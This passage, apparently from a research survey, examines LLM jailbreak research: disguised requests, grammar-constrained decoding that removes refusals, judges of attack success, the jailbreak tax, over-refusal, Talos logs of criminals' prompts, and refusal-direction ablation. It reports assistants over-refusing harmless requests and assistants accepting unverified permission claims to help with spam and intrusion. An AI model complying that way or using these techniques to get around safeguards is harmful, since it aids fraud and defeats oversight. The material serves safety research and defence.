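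Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many. Moussouris saw this as the harm she had predicted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objected that defenders do routine coding and debugging all day, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos.

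There is still a case for the classifier. Weaker models could find the flaws in Amazon's test, but a user could make the same request about a file with a subtle flaw that only Fable would find. A classifier given only the request and the code can't easily distinguish these situations. Anthropic therefore blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Whether the margin is justified depends on how often Fable finds flaws that other models miss and how much legitimate work the classifier interrupts, neither of which the published figures cover.

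### Where disguise ends and dual use begins

One way to tell a disguised request from a dual-use one, which could serve either attack or defence, is to restate it in plain words. Decoding a harmful Base64 message or extracting a harmful instruction from an unfinished program gives a request that the model would normally refuse. "Fix this code" is already in plain words and has no hidden meaning. But a good answer to it still contains much of what a security review would have revealed, because the repair shows where the flaw was.

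Better decoding won't help safeguards judge a request that is stated openly. That judgment depends on who is asking, whose software is involved and how much the answer would add to what the person could already do. A request can also both seek harmful code and disguise it, as when someone splits a project across a codebase so that each piece looks like routine work.

After the redeployment, Anthropic published the categories that its security classifiers are meant to distinguish.

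| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large share as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

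Under these categories, the review that Fable refused was probably low-risk dual use, at least for the flaws in Amazon's test. Fixing the publicly known flaws should count as benign. The planted flaws are less clear because nobody had pointed them out to the model, though they may have been simple enough for fixing them to count as benign too. But the new classifier blocks the reported technique almost every time. Either the technique involved more than the repair request, which the manual steps make plausible, or the classifier blocks some work that Anthropic lists as benign.

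The same post proposes a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a technique extends what an attacker can do, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If the technique adds nothing to what existing tools can do, it scores 0 whatever the other factors. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but one that does so today would score 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

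This scale suits the Fable episode better than an attack success rate. Using a success rate means assuming that every refusal was correct, which is hard to defend when someone asks for a review of their own code.

### Markup and function calls

Much of the text that models now handle is written for programs to read, in formats such as JSON or XML, a markup language that puts labels around pieces of text. In a *function call*, a model writes the name of an operation and the values it needs, and other software carries it out. A kitchen assistant might write:

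```json
{"function": "set_oven", "arguments": {"celsius": 230}}
```

Data formats such as JSON and XML can also carry a request. In their paper on mathematics, Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work that used both to mask harmful intent. The words usually stay readable, as they do in a program, but they may look like settings or records instead of a request. Guards that check an agent's tool logs have to read a lot of text like this.

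Function calls also change what counts as a harmful answer. A call that sets an oven to 230 degrees is fine if someone is baking bread, but dangerous if there is a plastic tray inside. The call is the same in both cases, so checking its wording can't distinguish them.

### Constrained decoding

A program that expects JSON may fail if it receives an ordinary sentence instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Grammar Guides the Attack* that even strong models sometimes get complex formats wrong, so providers enforce the format as the model writes. The developer supplies a *schema*, which describes the fields the answer must have, and software turns it into a *grammar*, a set of rules for which strings are valid. In *constrained decoding*, the model may choose only tokens that keep its output valid under that grammar.

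In 2023 this was mainly a tool for people who ran their own models. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that it would not work with services such as OpenAI's, because they did not reveal the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Providers have since built it into their services. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, for example, promises JSON answers and function calls that always match the developer's schema.

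Let *P*(*y*) be the probability that the model would write the reply *y* to a given prompt if it were free to write anything, and let *L*(*G*) be all the strings that the grammar *G* allows. Ideally, constrained decoding would give each reply the probability

*P*_G(*y*) = *P*(*y*) / Σ *P*(*z*), if *y* is in *L*(*G*)

*P*_G(*y*) = 0, if it is not

The sum runs over every string *z* in *L*(*G*). Invalid replies get probability zero, and the probabilities of valid replies increase proportionally so that they add up to 1.

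*GrammarRL* (2026) explains that that sum is generally impractical to compute because it covers every possible complete reply. The software instead works one token at a time. It sets to zero the probability of each token that could not lead to a valid reply, rescales the other probabilities and uses them to pick the next token.

The two procedures can give quite different results. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives the example of a grammar for strings of five binary digits in which a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros. This allows 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, for a total of 17. If the model has no preference among them, 00000 should have a probability of 1/17. Choosing digit by digit gives it 1/2, because the model picks the first digit without accounting for how many valid strings start with it.

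Both procedures give a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" zero probability if it is not in *L*(*G*), no matter how likely it would be under the model alone. In the table's example, a user asks a kitchen assistant for a secret bread recipe that a developer has trained it not to give out. The table uses invented numbers and the ideal formula.

| Reply | No grammar | Grammar allows only JSON | Grammar also allows a refusal |
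|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in a sentence | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| JSON containing the recipe | 3% | 60% | 3% |
| JSON with an empty list of steps | 2% | 40% | 2% |

The model is the same in all three columns. Its training made the refusal very likely, but put little pressure on the model to make the empty list more likely than the recipe, since both were rare. Once the refusal is removed, what the user gets depends on how likely the other two replies are relative to each other.

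Many schemas accidentally leave room for a refusal, because a free-text field can hold one. But a model that has learned to refuse at the start of an ordinary reply may not refuse halfway through filling in a form. Zhang, Li and colleagues, and Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, found that attackers could exploit constrained decoding on leading models, including GPT-5.

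### Keeping a refusal possible

The simplest remedy, which follows from the last column of the table, is to make a refusal valid whatever the schema requires. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the model can still refuse an unsafe request, and the API returns the refusal in a separate value outside the developer's schema. A program can check for that value before it reads the answer. But the model still has to detect the harm and refuse, and GPT-5 was vulnerable even though OpenAI's service allows refusals in this way.

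People who run open-weight models can also leave the option out, so a developer may want the model to behave safely without it. Zhang, Lu and Li trained models to prefer harmless, unrelated code over harmful code when they could not refuse in words, and to still prefer a refusal when they could. In the table's example, this makes the harmless reply far more likely than the recipe. They used many different pieces of code because a grammar could easily exclude a single standard reply. The training brought the attack success rate below its level without any attack, and performance on ordinary programming tasks fell only slightly. However, if the model misjudged an honest user's request, the user would get irrelevant code and no explanation, which may be harder to notice than a refusal.

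A provider can also audit schemas before using them. Schemas contain text, such as field names and descriptions, that a guard will miss if it reads only the user's message. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that a basic audit stopped the simpler of their two attacks. The other still succeeded 75.8% of the time when a guard examined the message and the schema together. Some schemas are harmful by themselves, but others are harmful only in combination with what the model then writes.

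A guard can still check the finished output, however the model came to write it. It should join the fields and read them as one answer, since each may look harmless alone. Anthropic also uses classifiers that work while an answer is still arriving. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* explains that when one of these intervenes, the reply ends with a marker giving "refusal" as the reason it stopped. The user's program may already have received part of a JSON object, so it has to discard the fragment and treat the marker as the answer. The guard has to check function calls before the software runs them, because nobody can take back a command that has already run.

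## What attack success rates measure, and what real misuse looks like

An attack success rate depends on which answers a judge, either a person or a program, counts as harmful. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep its bread recipes secret, and a user gets past the training by asking in Zulu. The model replies, "Gather your ingredients, combine them, bake the dough and check the result." Nobody could bake a loaf from that reply, but many judges would count the attack as a success because the model did not refuse.

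### Judges that reward empty answers

A real case of this kind prompted Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, to examine how researchers score jailbreaks. Yong and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 43% of requests in Scots Gaelic, and had printed the beginning of one answer. Souly and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same request three times and read the full answers. All three began much like the printed one, then advised the reader to plan, gather materials, build and test, without giving any usable detail. One request isn't enough to disprove the 43% figure, but they found similarly empty answers in the results of several other jailbreaks.

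Their remedy was a judge that measures how much an answer would help. A language model decides whether the answer is a refusal (*r* = 1) or not (*r* = 0), then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is. The ratings run from 1 to 5, and a program rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The score is

score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c*) / 2

The vague bread recipe might get the lowest rating for being specific (*s* = 0) and the second lowest for being convincing (*c* = 0.25), for a score of 0.125. A full recipe would score close to 1.

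Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers on the same scale and compared several automatic judges with the median human rating. The last column of the table shows the correlation between each judge's ranking of the jailbreak methods and the human ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is the exact reverse.

| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for words of refusal | +0.48 | −0.39 |
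| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal words gave scores that were off by almost half the scale, and it tended to rank the methods in the wrong order. Two of the judges had almost no bias, so good judges have existed since 2024.

Researchers can still get very different results from the same answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench. One attack translated each request into the four low-resource languages used by Yong and colleagues and kept the best of the four replies. The table shows this attack's results across the 150 combinations of request and model.

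| Judge | Successes | Rate | Rank among the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for words of refusal | 144 | 96.0% | First |
| Trained classifier | 94 | 62.7% | First |
| Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions | 4 | 2.7% | Last |

Nobody had checked Qwen3's judgements against human ones in this setting. But the researchers read the 50 replies from the model Vicuna that a scoring program had picked as best, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The lowest figure is therefore probably closest to the truth for these models. Yong and colleagues counted translations alone as unclear, so their results don't contain this error, although they could still have counted a vague answer as harmful.

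Lowering all the older figures by the same proportion would not correct them. The trained classifier counted far more successes than Qwen3 for translated requests, but it counted none for an attack that hides the request in layers of fiction, where Qwen3 counted 56 out of 150.

The number of tries affects the success rate as much as the judge does. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the 50 requests in plain English, without an attack, 100 times each. With a single try, none had succeeded under any judge. With 100 tries, the share of requests that succeeded at least once was 100% when judged by the search for words of refusal, 50% when judged by Qwen3, and about 42% in a rough reading by one of the researchers. If tries were independent and every request had the same chance of success, a 0.7% chance per try would be enough to reach 50%. An attack that gets 20 to 40 tries per request,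 as Huang and colleagues' random alphabets did, should therefore be compared with plain requests that get the same number.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, then with 100 tries per request it would count about 63% of requests as successful attacks, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

### The jailbreak tax

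An answer can be detailed and convincing but wrong. Disguise makes this more likely, because the model has to decode the request, and perhaps encode its reply, while it works on the problem. Souly and colleagues tested how 37 jailbreak methods affected the answers of Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin would answer without a jailbreak, any drop in quality had to come from the methods. The methods that best overcame other models' refusals tended to get the worst answers from Dolphin. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions.

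Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the loss without having to grade dangerous answers. They took questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them, either by instruction or by further training. Then they attacked the models and marked the answers. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

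tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under attack) / original accuracy

Accuracy under attack covers only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't count as mistakes. If a model normally gets 80% right and 60% under attack, the tax is 25%.

The tax varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of primary-school word problems. Under an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, the tax reached 91%, leaving an accuracy of about 8%. Filling the prompt with examples of answered questions reduced accuracy very little, so the model had not lost its mathematical skill when it learned to refuse. Translation was the only one of the eight attacks that changed the representation. On the hardest competition problems, it reduced the model's accuracy by more than 40%, from 44.5% to below 27%.

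In one test of a commercial model's own refusals, researchers reworded math problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 93% of them. Two attacks got the model to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by as much as 26% compared with the same problems about unicorns and potions.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and its jailbreak tax, the drop in the model's accuracy. Souly and colleagues had found that more successful methods did more damage to the model's performance. The difference may come from the choice of attacks. Either way, the success rate is a poor guide to what an attacker gains. If an attack gets answers to 90 of 100 questions and 10% of those answers are correct, the attacker has 9 correct answers. An attack that gets only 40 answers, 70% of them correct, gives the attacker 28.

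The tax was no smaller for larger models in these tests, which went up to Llama 3.1 405B. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a substantial loss of performance in a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. The researchers used two attacks that scatter a request across a longer text and disguise the answer. They tested them on harmless questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and let the model reason before it answered.

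| Condition | Accuracy | Jailbreak tax |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.2% | – |
| First attack | 32.3% | 56% |
| Second attack | 49% | 34% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack left Opus 4 with only about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the second left it with about half. Anthropic was more worried by the difference between the two attacks than reassured by the average, because the difference suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce the model's ability less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that a strong model under a skilled attack can keep much of its ability.

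How much protection the tax gives also depends on the task. Someone who asks for a program can run it, see that it fails and ask again, but a mistake in a long laboratory procedure may be hard to find.

### A model that refuses everything

Empty and wrong answers make an attack look more effective than it is. A low success rate can mislead in the other direction if a model refuses every request in a certain form, whether harmful or harmless. The harm gap, which is the difference between a model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, can reveal this. The most careful measurement of the gap so far is in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, which Zhang and colleagues at Northeastern University published in September 2026.

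The experiment used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, so that a model could not separate the two sets by subject. The disguise replaced 21 Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes and put the text in a template labeling it as encoded. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each received all 200 requests in both plain and disguised form. The table gives the refusal rates, with the harm gap in percentage points.

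| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Gap | Disguised, harmful | Disguised, harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

In plain text, Llama refuses 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, a gap of 82 percentage points. When the requests are disguised, it refuses 99% of both, so the gap is zero. A test with only harmful requests would make Llama look like the safest of the four models under disguise, even though it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The same test would suggest that disguising requests makes Mistral much safer, because its refusals of harmful requests rise from 38% to 91%, but its refusals of harmless requests rise even more.

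When asked to decode the disguised text, the models succeeded between 88% and 98% of the time, and about equally often on harmful and harmless requests. Llama was therefore refusing harmless questions that it could usually decode.

### The template and the letters

Attack papers usually compare a plain request with an encoded one inside a template, so the two requests differ in both encoding and template. Zhang and colleagues reran the models with a third condition, in which the template still announced an encoding but contained ordinary text. These are the harm gaps in percentage points.

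| Model | Plain text | Template, ordinary text | Template, lookalike letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 16 | −1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82 | 80 | 55 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 80 | 52 | 43 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 48 | 27 |

On Llama, the template alone, with no letters changed, accounted for 67 of the 84 points lost and raised refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. On Qwen, the template made almost no difference, and the lookalike letters caused the loss. Two models can therefore have similar refusal rates in a "cipher" test for different reasons, and one of those reasons, the template, is unrelated to ciphers. The role and examples in CipherChat's prompts raised a similar problem.

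A second disguise, Unicode's mathematical bold letters, gave different results. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so some of its harm gap remained. Qwen's gap was 77 points, close to its gap in plain text. Mistral couldn't read the bold letters and refused everything, so it would have looked perfectly safe in a test with only harmful requests.

This second result also weakens Zhang and colleagues' claim that models refuse disguised harmful requests at nearly the same rate. With lookalike letters, the refusal rates were all between 91% and 99%, but with bold letters, the three models that could read them ranged from 44% to 86%. Refusal rates on harmful requests can therefore sometimes distinguish models, but nobody can tell when without also testing harmless requests.

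### What further training changed

Tülu 3's developers published a version of the model from each stage of its later training, so Zhang and colleagues could measure the harm gap at each one. The first stage trains on example answers, the second on preferences between pairs of answers, and the third uses reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

| | After examples | After preferences | After reinforcement learning |
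|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful refused | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Plain, harmless refused | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Plain, harm gap | 55 | 79 | 80 |
| Lookalikes, harmful refused | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Lookalikes, harmless refused | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Lookalikes, harm gap | 20 | 29 | 46 |

From the first stage to the last, refusals of disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change of five requests that could be due to chance. A conventional test would have shown no improvement, or a slight decline. But the harm gap under disguise rose by 26 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 38. The training carried over to disguised requests, but the gap in plain text also rose by 25 points, so the gap under disguise stayed about as far below it as before.

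Most of the gain came from the model refusing fewer harmless requests, and it did not refuse more harmful ones. Reports of the gap should therefore include both refusal rates. A model that refuses 100% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones has the same gap as a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, but a developer worried about weapons would treat the two models very differently.

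### How far the result reaches

All the models were small and open, and only the lookalike letters passed the researchers' checks on every model. The training result comes from one developer's recipe. With 100 requests in each cell, differences of less than about 15 points between models are uncertain. Because refusal rates were high, it is also unclear whether the disguise removed the distinction between harmful and harmless requests or just pushed the refusal rates for both towards 100%.

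GPT-5 mini judged the replies, and its instructions told it to count a reply as a refusal even if it only repeated the request or was irrelevant. Two models from other developers checked a sample and classed 63% and 49% of these "refusals" as repetitions or irrelevant replies. Many of the models' failures to help were therefore probably due to confusion rather than caution, although leaving out the repetitions hardly changed the harm gaps for lookalike letters.

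A larger model did better on a related task. Maskey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet only to decipher text, not to act on it. When each letter was shifted three places, it deciphered 99% of harmless texts exactly but only 64% of harmful instructions. When it failed, its output matched almost none of the text, which suggests that it was refusing. Maskey and colleagues count this as excessive caution, since deciphering a sentence is not the same as obeying it. But Claude must have noticed what the ciphered text was about to treat the two sets so differently, so the collapse in Llama 3.1 8B does not happen in every model.

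Wei and colleagues included a single control question in 2023, but few researchers since then have checked whether models also wrongly flag harmless requests in disguise. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on disguised requests and found only one, by Handa and colleagues, that reported how often this happened. The rate reached 40% for gpt-oss-20b under one cipher. For most published attacks, then, nobody knows whether a low success rate came from good judgement or from a general refusal of strange text.

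### What criminals typed

Laboratory tests start from a method that someone chose to study, so they can't show which methods criminals use. Some direct evidence comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which Cisco's security research group, Talos, published in August 2026. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex save users' prompts on their computers. Talos collected and read prompts that hackers and fraudsters had left exposed.

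Talos found no sophisticated encoding. People usually claimed to have permission, for example by saying they owned the server or were taking part in a security competition, and the model complied. Others split a project into harmless-looking pieces or described it in neutral words. One fraudster saved a claim of authorisation in the assistant's long-term memory so he would not have to repeat it.

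In one case, an operator was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The assistant objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The operator replied that the recipients were former users of his site. The assistant accepted this without evidence and withdrew its objection. It also offered an innocent explanation, which the operator had not thought of, for the mailing lists' suspicious names. The assistant could read everything in the conversation, so a better decoder would not have helped.

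The assistants sometimes refused. One asked for written authorisation before running an exploit against a live website. Another repeatedly objected to a man's tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after writing the basic version. A Spanish-speaking operator got refusals when he looked for flaws in other people's apps, so he switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work.

The people in these records wrote in Turkish, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese as well as English. Talos treats their languages as evidence of where they came from, not as a way around safeguards. In one case, an assistant recognised and declined a request for a Portuguese form designed to steal passwords. All these languages are widely used, so the example has little bearing on less widely used ones such as Zulu or Somali.

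Also in August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* and OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) covered a finding by the security company Adversa AI that encrypted instructions, including ones placed in web pages, could get past an assistant's safeguards.

### Who is missing from the logs

Talos could read these records only because the hackers had exposed them by accident, as Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). People who take more care with their own security are less likely to appear in the collection, and they may also take more care with their prompts. However, some of the hackers in the collection were highly skilled.

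The tasks in these records are a narrower sample than the people. The records come mostly from coding tools and cover break-ins, fraud, spam and the search for software flaws. Much of this work is dual-use, so a user can plausibly claim to have permission, and Biasini pointed out that models have to support people who do such work for a living. No similar claim would make a request for a chemical weapon acceptable. Someone who wanted one would have more reason to disguise the request, and the red-teamers who test Anthropic's weapons safeguards do use disguises, including the two that lowered Opus 4's scores.

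The logs are therefore good evidence that many criminals don't need ciphers to get help with software, but weak evidence about whether ciphers would work, since people who get what they want by asking have no reason to try them. If developers started to check claims of permission, some of these users might start disguising their requests, while others would probably switch models, as the Spanish-speaking operator did.

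## Refusal and harm recognition inside the model

When a model answers a harmful request written in Zulu or Base64, it may not have recognised the harm (a *recognition failure*), or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway (a *refusal failure*). The model's answer doesn't show which failure occurred, and neither does the harm gap, which is based only on whether the model refused. Researchers have therefore looked for the difference in the model's activations. Outsiders can't see the activations of commercial models, so most of this work uses open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

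### A direction for refusal

At each layer of a model, every token has an activation, usually a list of several thousand numbers. These numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked whether one direction in this space controls refusal.

They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the formatting tokens that come after the user's message and before the reply. For a given layer and token, the candidate direction is the difference between two averages:

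*r* = *μ* − *ν*

Here *μ* is the mean activation on the harmful instructions and *ν* is the mean on the harmless ones. If an activation had only two numbers, with *μ* = (4, 5) and *ν* = (1, 1), then *r* would be (3, 4). Each combination of layer and formatting token gives a candidate for *r*, so the researchers tested them all on other instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

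They tested this *refusal direction* by removing it and by adding it. Removing it, which they call *ablation*, changes every activation *x* to

*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to a length of 1 and the dot product *r̂* · *x* measures how far *x* extends in that direction. In the example, *r̂* = (0.6, 0.8). If *x* = (5, 5), the dot product is 7, and subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *r*. Adding the direction is simpler. The average harmless activation, (1, 1), becomes (4, 5), the average harmful one.

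Arditi and colleagues did this to 13 open models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. Anyone with a model's weights can make the removal permanent, so refusal training alone gives an open-weight model little protection.

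The word "single" in the paper's title may be too strong. After the direction was permanently removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% of test requests with no standing instructions but only 23% with Meta's default instructions, so something else could evidently still make it refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because a request is unclear or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, although those for safety refusals were more alike. Steering a model along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

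The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the *r* computed with this formula could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, resolved much of this ambiguity by studying cases where models answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. These mistakes make it possible to distinguish a model's recognition of harm from its refusal. The researchers checked whether the model's internal activations for each mistake were closer to those for harmful requests it refused or harmless requests it answered. They did this at the last token of the user's request and again at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting added after the request.

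| Mistake | At the end of the request, it resembles | At the end of the prompt, it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Harmful requests | Answered requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless requests | Refused requests |

The activations reflect the request's harmfulness at its last token and refusal a few tokens later. Subtracting averages in the same way gives a *harmfulness direction* at the earlier token and a refusal direction at the later one.

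Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

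The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because a push towards refusal alone would not produce "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a typical word of refusal. The refusal direction could therefore have produced it however the model had classified the request. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by producing words of refusal.

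The two failures need different remedies. After a refusal failure, the information about harm is already in the model, so developers have to make the model act on it or use a separate system to detect it. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier that uses the model's own activations to detect harmful requests. On harmful requests reworded to be persuasive, the version for Alibaba's Qwen2 correctly classified 75%, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. Developers now use related classifiers, called probes, as production safeguards. Probes can't fix a recognition failure, because the model lacks the information they would detect. The model instead needs safety examples in the new representation, or a way to convert the request into a familiar form before judging it.

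### One refusal direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that refusal works the same way across languages, so a different mechanism doesn't explain why models refuse less in Yoruba or Thai. They translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages, computed the refusal direction from the English prompts, and removed it while the models answered prompts in each language. Refusals fell sharply in all of them. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well as the English one.

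Adding the English direction restored many refusals. In Yoruba, it cut Gemma 2 9B's compliance with harmful prompts from 58% to 28%. In most other languages, it cut the model's compliance to zero.

If the mechanism is shared, something must fail to activate it. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when each point lies close to its own group and far from the other. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

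| Language | Harmful prompts not refused | Separation score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English has the highest separation score, but the score explains little about refusals in the other languages. Yoruba has the second-highest score and by far the fewest refusals, while German has the lowest score and almost as many refusals as English. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to harmful prompts that lie close together without being well separated from the harmless ones. If they are right, the score doesn't measure the separation between harmful and harmless prompts that their explanation depends on.

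Another weakness of the Yoruba figure is that a classifier counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance. When Dahir tested the same Llama model in Somali, 81% of its replies were unclear, so many of the Yoruba replies counted as compliance may have been unclear too.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) looked for both kinds of failure across 18 languages. They paired 385 harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar structure and length. In each language, they trained probes to distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones using the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

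In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the probes scored 0.85 or more, although the models often failed to refuse. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the activations encoded the harm but did not move far enough along the refusal direction. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes scored close to chance in the later layers, so the models seem to have stopped representing the harm by then. On this account, the models mostly recognize harmful requests in Swahili but fail to refuse them, while in Zulu they often fail to recognize the harm as well.

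This fits Aziz and colleagues' finding that small models often registered harm in low-resource languages without refusing, but the division between recognizing harm and refusing is less clear than this suggests. The harmless prompts were made by replacing the harmful phrases, so a probe could score well by detecting certain words, whether or not the model had connected them with harm. Ifebi and colleagues also sorted each language and layer by type of failure. They found no case where the harm signal was strong but the refusal signal was suppressed. In most cases, both were weak.

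Changing the script can affect refusal more than changing the language. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 15% of the harmful prompts in Hindi, but 99% of the same prompts when the Hindi was in Latin letters, as many people type it. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that the change of script destroys the model's representation of harm, but their probe results are for ordinary translations and don't test this directly. For Yoruba, which already uses Latin letters, changing the script instead made two of the models refuse nearly everything.

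### Role play, rewriting and code

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three attacks that had succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B. The first asks the model to play a character without rules, the second has another model keep rewriting the request, and the third, CodeAttack, puts the request into an unfinished program. They measured the harm and refusal signals after the model had read the prompt, and again over the first 32 tokens of its answer.

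| Prompt | Harm signal after reading | Refusal signal after reading | Signals while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong | Both strong |
| Role play | Strong | Suppressed | Both strong |
| Rewritten request | Suppressed | Strong | Both strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both moderate |

With role play, the model seems to recognize the harm but fail to refuse, whereas CodeAttack seems to keep it from recognizing the harm, since its activations after reading the program were close to those for harmless prompts. The harm signal partly returned, but only after the model had started writing a compliant answer.

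The rewritten requests are harder to explain because they had a strong refusal signal and still got harmful answers. That shouldn't happen if the signal is enough to make a model refuse. Either the measurement picks up something other than refusal, or the model needs both the harm signal and the refusal signal to refuse. Chua and colleagues treat all three patterns as ways of separating harm from refusal, but they don't resolve this conflict with Arditi and colleagues' result.

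GPT-4o identified most of Liang and colleagues' harmful programs when asked to look for harm, so a weak harm signal during a coding task doesn't show that the model can't recognise the harm.

The signal's return during the answer is encouraging for defence, but these answers were in ordinary text or code. Asking for the reply in cipher might suppress the later signal too, and none of the three attacks tests that.

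### Do probes work on attacks they have not seen?

If all successful attacks changed activations in the same way, a probe trained on known attacks would also detect new ones. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts that used 35 methods, including leetspeak. They trained probes on five open models to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

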